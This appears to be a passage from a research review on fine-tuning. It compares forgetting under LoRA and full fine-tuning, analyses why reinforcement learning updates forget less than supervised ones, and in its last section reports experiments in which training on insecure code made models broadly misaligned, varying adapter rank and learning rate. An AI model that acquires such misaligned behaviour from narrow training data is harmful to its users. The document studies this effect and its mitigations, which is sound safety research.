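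A model that changes less will naturally forget less, so forgetting is best compared between models that have learned equally well. On that basis, Biderman and colleagues judged LoRA preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics. Shuttleworth and colleagues argued that poorer learning could not explain the difference in forgetting between their RoBERTa models, which had learned about equally well.

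The learning rate complicates both results. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning over a range of learning rates, whereas Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the rate that learned best. On GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, but only when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Higher adapter ranks also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Liu and colleagues reproduced the older finding when they kept only the best learning rate for each method, so the two studies' data do not conflict. Their larger experiment, on LLaMA2-7B, used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already favoured full fine-tuning, so the new evidence for full fine-tuning on code comes only from the much smaller GPT-2.

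*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) added facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA at r = 16 and with full fine-tuning. The two methods learned almost the same number of new answers in each of four subject tests and forgot similar shares of the old ones, such as 20.1% and 21.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Liu and colleagues give an approximation that helps to explain why results differ so much between set-ups. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, so a small change Δθ in the weights raises that loss by about

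½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 0.5, and the same step along the second raises it by 0.005. The two updates can have the same spectrum and differ a hundredfold in forgetting. Halving either step cuts the damage to a quarter, so a lower learning rate can outweigh any difference in rank.

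*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) also links forgetting to the size of the update. Its analysis of a simplified attention model suggests an abrupt transition to forgetting as the update's norm grows, and another as the network gets deeper.

### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI with r = 8 at several learning rates and measured forgetting at each epoch as the loss on text similar to the pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.97. Across checkpoints of LLaMA2-7B adapters trained on code and mathematics, it was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with test accuracy in either set of models (−0.34 and −0.32), so a developer who measured only accuracy on the trained task would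 miss the difference in forgetting.

The 0.97 comes from one task and one adapter rank. Higher learning rates and longer training increase both the intruder count and the loss, so some correlation would appear even if intruders were harmless. To test for a causal role, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix and changed its strength after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

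Here σᵢ is the intruder's singular value, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0.5 halves the intruder, and 0 removes it. The table gives the results for LLaMA2-7B with λ = 0.5. Forgetting is how much fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss.

| Training data | r | Change in test accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
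| Mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
| Mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Halving the intruders reduced forgetting in every case, usually with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On RoBERTa, it reduced forgetting by 11 to 45% and accuracy by at most 2.7%. Stronger cuts could reduce accuracy much more, as when the mathematics adapter with r = 16 lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

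In a control experiment, shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength in each RoBERTa matrix increased forgetting. This rules out the explanation that shrinking any strong direction helps. But the original vector came from pretraining, so it is unsurprising that weakening it did damage. A stricter comparison would shrink the whole adapter until it lost as much energy as it does when the intruders are shrunk, since any step back towards the original weights should undo some forgetting. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that intruders account for much of the damage, but not that targeting them works better than scaling down the whole adapter.

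RoBERTa adapters trained with α fixed at 8 for every rank were about as accurate as those trained with α = 2r, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Their effective rank was also lower. At r = 768, it stayed below 100 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r.

Among LoRA adapters, a lower effective rank went with more forgetting. The pattern reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which had a higher effective rank (above 400) and usually forgot more. Effective rank therefore could not explain the differences they observed. The count of intruder dimensions has a similar weakness. Full fine-tuning produces almost none and still forgets, so a count of zero is evidence of little forgetting only for a LoRA adapter.

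### Separating the threshold from the size of the update

Xie and Alanwar tested whether passing the threshold matters beyond the size of the update. They multiplied adapters by increasing factors and recorded the factor at which perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, exceeded 1.5 times that of the base model. For 16 adapters, this factor had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold and was typically 1.4 times the threshold. An adapter with a stronger update should reach both points at smaller factors, so this correlation alone does not separate the effect of intruders from that of update size.

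The next experiment compared updates of the same total norm in different layers. In a Mistral-7B adapter at twice its deployed strength, 221 layers were above their thresholds according to the formula. Adding an update only in those layers raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while adding one only in the other layers raised it to 39. The contrast was much weaker on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B at four times the deployed strength, the increases were 4.20 and 2.69, and the ratio on Llama-3.1-8B was also about 1.5.

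Matching the norm rules out the overall size of the change as the explanation, but the two conditions still change different layers, and the layers above the threshold might be more sensitive for other reasons. The largest effect also occurred in a model that both changes had badly damaged, at a strength that would not be used in practice.

The practical benefit of treating layers separately looks small. Xie and Alanwar lowered α in each layer of the Mistral adapter so that the layer's strongest direction would end at 70% of the threshold. The increase in perplexity from fine-tuning fell by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, with no loss on the mathematics task. A single lower α for all layers, matched to the same average, did about as well. Halving the learning rate did at least as well, with a perplexity increase of 1.12, a GSM8K score of 68.8% and the best retention on a test of common sense. Halving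 it on Qwen2.5-7B, whose layers were mostly far below their thresholds, changed little because fine-tuning had caused little forgetting. The formula can therefore help a developer judge when to try a lower α or learning rate, but using it to set α layer by layer has not been shown to work better than these simpler changes.

### Training on several tasks in sequence

Repeatedly fine-tuning the same model may cause it to accumulate intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. To test an earlier task, they first retrained its output layer, so the scores reflect what the rest of the network had retained. LoRA lost performance faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, although it usually forgets less when a model is fine-tuned on a single task. The lowest ranks accumulated the most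 intruder dimensions and did worst.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite. Pandey fine-tuned BERT-base on four language tasks in sequence, and accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA at r = 8. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

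The final accuracies, which averaged 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA, suggest that LoRA had learned very little. Adding back the accuracy each model lost on the three earlier tasks gives averages of about 79% and 60% just after training on each task. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four datasets. Pandey found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, which fits the same explanation. The result is weak evidence against the reversal that Shuttleworth and colleagues observed, although their experiment covers only one small model and one order of tasks.

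### Damage in the weak directions

If full fine-tuning forgets without intruders, something else in its update must cause the forgetting. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) attributes it to the many weak directions. The paper treats the update as a few strong directions that carry the task, plus noise that training has no reason to remove. For a square matrix, its method deletes every direction whose singular value is less than 2.858 times the median. This cutoff comes from random matrix theory and would delete almost all of a pure-noise update.

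They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. Deleting the weak directions recovered 81% of the losses on average, while keeping 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the accuracy on the trained task.

Unlike the intruder experiments, this one compares the spectral edit with moving the whole model part of the way back to its original weights. Moving the whole model recovered 76% of the losses, which is within the margin of error of the spectral edit's result, but kept only 56% of the incidental gains. The spectral edit therefore seems to separate useful changes from harmful ones better than a uniform reduction does, though the two edits may not have shrunk the update by the same amount.

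Abro and Tahir would keep the strong directions and delete the weak ones, while Shuttleworth and colleagues would shrink a strong direction. Both can be right because they studied different kinds of update. A LoRA update with r = 16 has no long tail of weak directions to remove. Anyone trying to locate forgetting in a finished model therefore needs to know how it was trained before choosing which part of the spectrum to inspect.

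### Forgetting is not breadth

None of these results measures breadth, meaning how far a newly trained behaviour spreads. A model can lose some general knowledge without becoming deceptive, and the poisoned-recipe experiment showed that harmful behaviour can spread without forgetting.

Forgetting and emergent misalignment can overlap when a model forgets its safety training. Abro and Tahir report that deleting weak directions restored safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened. However, an intruder dimension shows only that a weight matrix has gained a strong new direction, not whether that direction makes the model's answers harmful. Shuttleworth et al. and Xie and Alanwar compared intruders with perplexity, pretraining loss and standard benchmarks, not with rates of misaligned answers, so their correlations cannot be used to estimate the risk of emergent misalignment.

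## Comparing supervised and reinforcement-learning updates

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less, even when both methods learn the new task equally well. The two methods also tend to change the weights differently. A forecaster could use those differences to predict forgetting, but it matters whether they cause the better retention or merely accompany it.

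Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised or reinforcement learning. They varied the training settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their average score on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The supervised models lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply on mathematics. The learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for supervised training, so a lower learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

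### Unchanged weights and 16-bit storage

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. They suggested that changing so few weights might be the reason reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities. These sparse updates were still nearly full rank. A matrix with few nonzero entries can have full rank, as a 4096 by 4096 identity matrix does with only 0.02% of its entries nonzero.

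Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. In a common set-up, the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and rounds it to bf16 each time the model runs. A weight near 0.02 that starts on a bf16 value must move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. One step of Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which in reinforcement learning is often about 0.000003. The rounded value therefore changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction, or more if some steps cancel out. Larger weights need larger changes because the spacing between bf16 values grows with their size.

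Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied five models with up to seven billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 30-billion-parameter model in five reinforcement-learning set-ups. In one of them, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were unchanged after an update. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32 bits, the sparsity vanished and the models performed just as well, so sparsity seems unlikely to explain the retention.

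The sparsity also depends more on the training data than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91% of the weights stayed the same when supervised training used the model's own correct answers, while preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Their explanation is that answers that are already likely under the model require little change to the weights. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

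### Do the updates avoid the principal directions?

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but argue that the sparsity reveals an underlying tendency of reinforcement learning to steer updates away from the principal directions of the original matrix, the singular vectors with the largest singular values. They also recounted unchanged weights with a stricter test. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any two weights within 0.00001 of each other as equal, which includes 0.000001 and 0.000002, even though more than a hundred bf16 values lie between them. Under the stricter test, 36 to 92% of weights were still unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised training.

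Their theory starts from the observation that each reinforcement-learning step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. For a small change Δ in the weights, the change in outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence defined below, is about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. If the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then a step that changes the outputs by at most K can have a length of at most about √(2K/μ).

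By Weyl's inequality, a small update cannot change the original singular values much. It also cannot rotate the k leading singular vectors much, because the sine of the rotation angle is at most σ₁(ΔW)/γ, where σ₁(ΔW) is the update's largest singular value and γ is the gap between the original matrix's kth singular value and the next. With a gap of 0.5 and σ₁(ΔW) = 0.05, the sine is at most 0.1, or about 6 degrees of rotation. These limits apply to any small update, including a supervised one, so they explain why small updates preserve the spectrum but not why reinforcement learning would avoid particular directions.

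The evidence for avoidance comes from the positions of the changed weights. Zhu and colleagues reconstructed each original matrix from its leading singular directions and called the largest entries of the reconstruction principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Five runs from the same model also changed many of the same positions. In one layer, 55 to 60% of the positions changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance.

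Rounding alone would produce much of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, so they need larger updates before their bf16 values change. Runs from the same model also start with the same large and small weights, so their visible changes should overlap even if training is not biased toward any direction.

An experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base also leaves open whether geometry or rounding explains which weights change. Zhu and colleagues rotated some attention matrices and reordered attention heads without changing the model's outputs. After training, the positions of the changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the original geometry steers the updates. But the rotations mix the matrices' entries while preserving every singular value, so the positions would stop matching under either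 explanation. A more informative test would keep the update in 32 bits and measure how much of its energy lies along the principal directions.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning with some of the weights frozen. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 53.8% when only the principal half of the weights was trained, 55.4% when only the other half was trained, and 57.4% when all weights were trained. Principal weights therefore seem less useful for this kind of training, though rounding could again have slowed their training. The experiment measured accuracy and the change in outputs, but not forgetting.

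### Spectral shift and the size of the update

Supervised training disturbs the original singular values much more than reinforcement learning does. *ISO* (2026) compares two models trained from the same Qwen2.5-14B weights, one by reinforcement learning and the other on answers from a stronger model. On its measure of singular-value shift, an update with no preferred directions scores about 1. Reinforcement learning averaged 1.9 and supervised training 873. The two runs also differed in their data and optimizer settings, so the training objective is only one possible reason for the gap.

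*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) cites a similar contrast, in which changes to the singular values account for a few percent of the size of reinforcement-learning updates and at least 15% of the size of supervised ones. These percentages depend on an update's size as well as its shape, and Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that supervised updates were 10 to 100 times larger than reinforcement-learning ones.

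With random matrices, a difference in update size alone can produce such a gap. When a tiny random update is added to a random 4096 by 4096 matrix, changes to the singular values make up about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the update's size. A random update 30% as large as the matrix multiplies every singular value by about √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044, which shifts the spectrum by 4.4% of the matrix's size, or about 15% of the update's size. Random updates can therefore resemble either training method, depending on their size. Most supervised updates are smaller than 30% of the weights, so size probably explains only part of the gap.

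The angle between supervised and reinforcement-learning updates also depends on whether one method is applied after the other. Developers usually run supervised training first and reinforcement learning afterwards, and many comparisons use consecutive stages of one such pipeline. *GRRR* (2026) finds that the two updates are nearly perpendicular in this setup. When the two methods start separately from the same base model, their updates are substantially more aligned.

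### How much one direction carries

Although reinforcement-learning updates have nearly full rank, much of their effect on reasoning may come from a single direction in each matrix. Cai and colleagues replaced each update with

‖ΔW‖ u₁v₁ᵀ

where u₁ and v₁ are the strongest output and input directions and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the update's energy. This gives the strongest direction all the energy of the original update. If it originally held 4% of the energy, its singular value is multiplied by five. Models with these rank-one updates reached 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained models on average, while supervised updates needed more directions.

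This figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper's summary describes it as the share of the improvement that one direction recovers. For example, if training raises accuracy from 75% to 80% and the rank-one model scores 79.2%, the rank-one model has 99% of the full model's accuracy but only 84% of the gain. The untrained model would score 94% by the ratio of accuracies.

Cai and colleagues suggest that this approximately low-rank structure may explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how the same replacement affects other abilities (*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*). The table shows their results for one 7-billion-parameter model.

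| Benchmark | Full reinforcement-learning update | Strongest direction only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| SafetyBench | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Three other models trained by reinforcement learning showed similar losses on nearly every test. A fifth model, whose training had included two supervised stages, improved on three of the four tests, and its safety score rose from 45.2 to 66.1. Moving all of an update's energy into one direction while keeping its size constant therefore usually hurt retention. This is evidence against the idea that concentration protects old abilities, but the replacement also discards every other direction, and some of those may have been useful. The directions themselves matter, since Altaf ruined a model's mathematical ability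 with an update that had the real singular values but random directions.

### Why training on the model's own answers changes less

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers sampled from its current version. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small image classifier that must tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even label counts as correct, so many different sets of output probabilities solve the task.

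Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. Reinforcement learning samples labels from the network and rewards only the even ones. It raises each even label's probability in proportion to how often the network sampled that label, so the even labels keep their relative probabilities. Once the network is 99% accurate, each even label has a probability of 19.8% and each odd label 0.2%. Supervised training that uses the label 0 for every even digit could reach the same accuracy with 95% on 0, 1% on each of the other even labels and 0.2% on each odd label.

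The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities π are from the original ones π₀:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. In this example it is 0.43 after reinforcement learning and 2.09 after supervised training, although both networks are equally accurate.

The preference for nearby solutions follows from a short argument. Let S be the set of correct answers and q any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

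KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀ restricted to S) − ln π₀(S)

where π₀(S) is the original probability of a correct answer. The last term does not depend on q, so the closest always-correct distribution is the original one with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. On-policy training moves towards this distribution at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to the nearest correct solution, but only under conditions that neural networks generally do not meet. The proof also measures divergence from the new distribution to the original, the reverse of the direction that predicted forgetting best in their experiments.

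Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training both in using the model's own (on-policy) answers and in lowering the probability of wrong ones. To test which difference mattered, one experiment compared four methods on chemistry questions, using either on-policy or outside answers, with or without wrong examples. Both on-policy methods preserved old abilities better and changed the model's outputs less. Including wrong examples made little difference.

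*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation for a simplified classifier. It shows that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because supervised training also fits their style, which can shift the boundaries between old categories. Idealized reinforcement learning avoids this because its reward does not distinguish between styles.

### Output divergence as a predictor of forgetting

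Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit classifier to compare possible predictors of forgetting. They trained it on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They did about 500 runs with each training method. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that is explained by a quadratic fit to each predictor.

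| Predictor | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Largest singular value of the update | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

All the output distances were measured on the new task. Forgetting followed the same KL curve for both training methods, whereas a large change in the weights did not always cause forgetting. The comparison includes no figure for rank because every method produced full-rank updates. It also omits measures that discount weak directions, such as stable rank, so it does not rule out a useful predictor based on the shape of the spectrum.

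The KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. But a developer can estimate it without knowing which old abilities to test, by running the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. It is also better supported as a predictor of forgetting than any weight measure in the table.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran two experiments that go beyond correlation. For the digit task, they calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions and used them for supervised training. These networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. In the second experiment, they trained a model on answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Supervised training can therefore retain old abilities as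 well as reinforcement learning does, given suitable data.

### Separating shape from size and data

Small steps also help retention in supervised training. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites studies in which lower learning rates preserved more of the model's general ability. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), raising the learning rate tenfold moved a Mistral model's outputs slightly further from the original model's. The lower rate would have reached the same distance with more steps, so the total change matters as well as the size of each step.

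A cleaner experiment would train one model on its own correct answers and another on outside answers, starting from the same weights and stopping at equal accuracy. It would also keep the update to each matrix the same size in both runs, so that size could not explain any remaining difference in forgetting. To test whether the shape of the spectrum matters, the experimenter would swap the singular values of the two updates while keeping each update's directions and total energy. Shape would matter if forgetting changed with the singular values while task accuracy stayed the same, but the spectrum would be a by-product if forgetting still depended on the original directions.

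Existing studies cover parts of this design. Shenfeld and colleagues changed the data but did not match the size or spectrum of the updates. Zhu and colleagues included a pair of Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores, one trained by each method, but did not measure forgetting. Ye and colleagues held the size fixed while changing the spectrum, but they also discarded most of the directions. The results favour on-policy data as the main reason for better retention, and suggest that the spectrum is preserved largely because the updates are small. The shape of the spectrum may have a separate effect, but these experiments are not enough to estimate how large it is.

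## Choosing an adapter rank when the data may cause broad misalignment

Developers who use LoRA must set the adapter rank r before training, often without having read every example in the dataset. If some examples are harmful, the rank might affect how far the harmful behaviour spreads. The original insecure-code experiment left this question open because Betley and colleagues used LoRA for every open model they trained. Their list of follow-up questions, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, includes how changing the LoRA rank or training all the weights affects the results.

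### The capacity hypothesis

One hypothesis is that small adapters are more likely to cause broad misalignment. Learning to write insecure code without changing any other behavior requires a specific skill. Behaving badly in general may be easier to learn, because an aligned model can already tell good conduct from bad and only needs to reverse its preference. An adapter with too little capacity for the specific skill might therefore lower its training loss by strengthening a general trait that makes insecure code more likely, whereas a larger adapter could learn only the skill.

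A commenter made this argument online soon after the original results appeared, and predicted that misalignment would be strongest and broadest at the lowest ranks. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI), Cundy (2025) predicts instead that very small adapters should be unable to learn anything new, so misalignment should first rise and then fall as r increases.

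### A peak near rank 50

Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and then declined, as predicted.

The evidence for the peak is weak. Misalignment rates were only around 2%, so even an estimate from 800 answers can be off by about one percentage point in either direction. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about how to make a quick buck. Most of the other questions produced little misalignment at any rank, and some followed a different pattern.

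Memory limits forced Cundy to use 4-bit quantization above r = 192. This could have contributed to the low misalignment rates at the highest ranks, but not to the start of the decline. Models with a lower loss also answered in code more often, and the judge tends to rate such answers as incoherent, which removes them from the count. The high-rank adapters still had statistically significant misalignment, which Cundy notes should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause.

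### A steady fall from rank 1 to rank 64

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, the general-purpose relative of Cundy's model, on the same insecure code. They trained adapters at four ranks and compared LoRA at r = 32 with full fine-tuning. Their rates are somewhat lower than the usual measure would give because they count incoherent answers in the total. The table shows results for the instruction-trained versions of the 32B models.

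| Study | Model and data | Method | Misaligned answers | Seeds | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | LoRA, 18 ranks from 2 to 512 | around 2%, highest near r = 50 | 3 per rank | – |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code | LoRA, r = 1 | 10.4% | 1 | 800 |
| | | LoRA, r = 8 | 7.4% | 1 | 800 |
| | | LoRA, r = 32 | 5.1% | 1 | 800 |
| | | LoRA, r = 64 | 1.3% | 1 | 800 |
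| | | LoRA, r = 32, further seeds | 3.4% | 4 | 3,200 |
| | | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 4 | 3,200 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, insecure code | LoRA, rank sweep | at most about 2% at any rank | 1 per rank | 800 per rank |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice | LoRA, r = 32 | 25.1% | 1 | 800 |
| | | Full fine-tuning | 22.1% | 1 | 800 |

On Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment fell with each increase in rank from r = 1 to r = 64. On the 7B and 14B models, it was low at every rank and did not peak at the lowest ones. Smaller models may be worse at distinguishing insecure code from ordinary code, in which case training on insecure code would not push them toward a harmful trait.

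The fall on the 32B model is less certain than it looks, because it comes from one seed per rank. Drake and Eberstadt also trained five adapters with different seeds at r = 32, and their rates were 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. The 1.3% at r = 64 is within that range. The 10.4% at r = 1 is almost twice the highest of the five, so it is better evidence of a real difference. Even if rank had no effect, four runs would come out in this order one time in 24.

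The comparison between r = 1 and r = 64 does fit the hypothesis in one important respect. About 10% of the code written with each adapter was insecure, so both had learned to produce insecure code to a similar degree, but the r = 1 adapter gave eight times as many misaligned answers.

### Why one sweep peaks and the other falls

The learning rate may explain why the two sweeps disagree. Drake and Eberstadt predicted that r = 1 would produce more misalignment than r = 64 at every learning rate, then tested this at three learning rates.

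| r | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 3.8% | 19.6% | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 0.155 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.145 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.142 |

The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the adapter with r = 1 learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while the one with r = 64 gave misaligned answers 5.1% of the time. At this learning rate, misalignment would rise from zero as rank increases, whereas in the sweep at 0.00001 it started high and fell. Both patterns would make sense if misalignment first increases and then decreases as an adapter learns more of the task. Cundy's smallest adapters may have been at the stage where misalignment was still increasing,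 and Drake and Eberstadt's smallest adapters may have already been near the peak.

Nobody has tested this explanation on Cundy's model. The two studies also differ in other ways that could matter, including the model's earlier training on code. Drake and Eberstadt used a plain text format for most of their runs. Misalignment at r = 32 was 4.8% with that format and 2.1% when they trained and tested with the model's own chat format. Because these rates are so low, some of the disagreement could also be noise.

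### Separating rank from how much the adapter has learned

Across the six runs in the table, ordered by falling training loss, misalignment within coherent prose rises from 0 to 15.8% and 19.6%, then falls to 8.1%, 3.1% and 1.7%. But every r = 64 adapter reached a lower loss than every r = 1 adapter, so these runs cannot show whether the extra capacity or the more complete learning reduced misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the result as a dose effect of rank and learning rate together.

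Training loss does not fully explain the misalignment rate either. In the first table, the run with r = 32 had a final loss between 0.133 and 0.144, slightly below the 0.145 for r = 64 at the same learning rate. Yet its misalignment rate was four times as high. One pair of runs is not enough to establish this, given how much results vary between seeds.

Answers in code can also make an adapter look safer than it is. When the learning rate for r = 1 rose from 0.00001 to 0.00003, the number of misaligned answers fell from 83 to 30 out of 800, mostly because the model had started answering ordinary questions with code. Coherent prose answers fell from about 525 to about 153, and a larger share of them were misaligned. Code answers do not explain the fall in misalignment across ranks at a learning rate of 0.00001, since the misaligned share of prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

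Training length matters even at a fixed rank. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code with r = 32 and compared each with a control trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds tested. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared.

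That seems to conflict with the results for Qwen2.5-32B, where adapters that had learned more were generally less misaligned. Misalignment may rise and then fall as an adapter learns more, and the two studies may have observed different stages. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for 43 steps with large batches and measured misalignment by having models complete sentences, while the other study trained for 750 steps. Neither study varied training time and rank together, so this explanation is only a possibility.

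A developer can reduce misalignment without changing the rank by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the task performance.

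### Full fine-tuning on insecure code

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code is better established than the effect of rank. With four seeds pooled, LoRA at r = 32 gave 3.4% misaligned answers on the instruction-trained model and 1.8% on the base model, compared with 0.3% and 0.1% for full fine-tuning. Across all five seeds, no fully fine-tuned model exceeded 0.75%. In four of the five instruction-trained pairs, LoRA training on insecure code produced clearly more misalignment than training on secure code.

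Drake and Eberstadt checked several alternative explanations. Their main LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different software and learning rates, so they also trained LoRA with the full fine-tuning script at the same learning rate. LoRA still gave 3.5%, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning.

The fully fine-tuned model answered in code 702 times out of 800, which left only 87 coherent prose answers to judge. Halving its learning rate raised that number to 429. Of these, 1.6% were misaligned, compared with 6.6% for LoRA in the rank sweep. Asking the fully fine-tuned Coder model to reason step by step raised its share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, with less than 2% misaligned.

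The checkpoints show no sign that full fine-tuning passed through a misaligned stage and later recovered. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, starting from step 11, when most answers were still in prose.

The training losses fit the capacity hypothesis less well. If capacity helps by letting the model fit the specific task, full fine-tuning should reach a lower loss than LoRA, but with the same software it ended at a higher one, 0.20 to 0.22 compared with 0.16 to 0.17. Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 0.000003 brought its loss down to LoRA's level, and misalignment stayed low, at 6 answers out of 800 compared with 2 for its secure-code control. So full fine-tuning seems to find a narrower solution for some reason other than a better fit.

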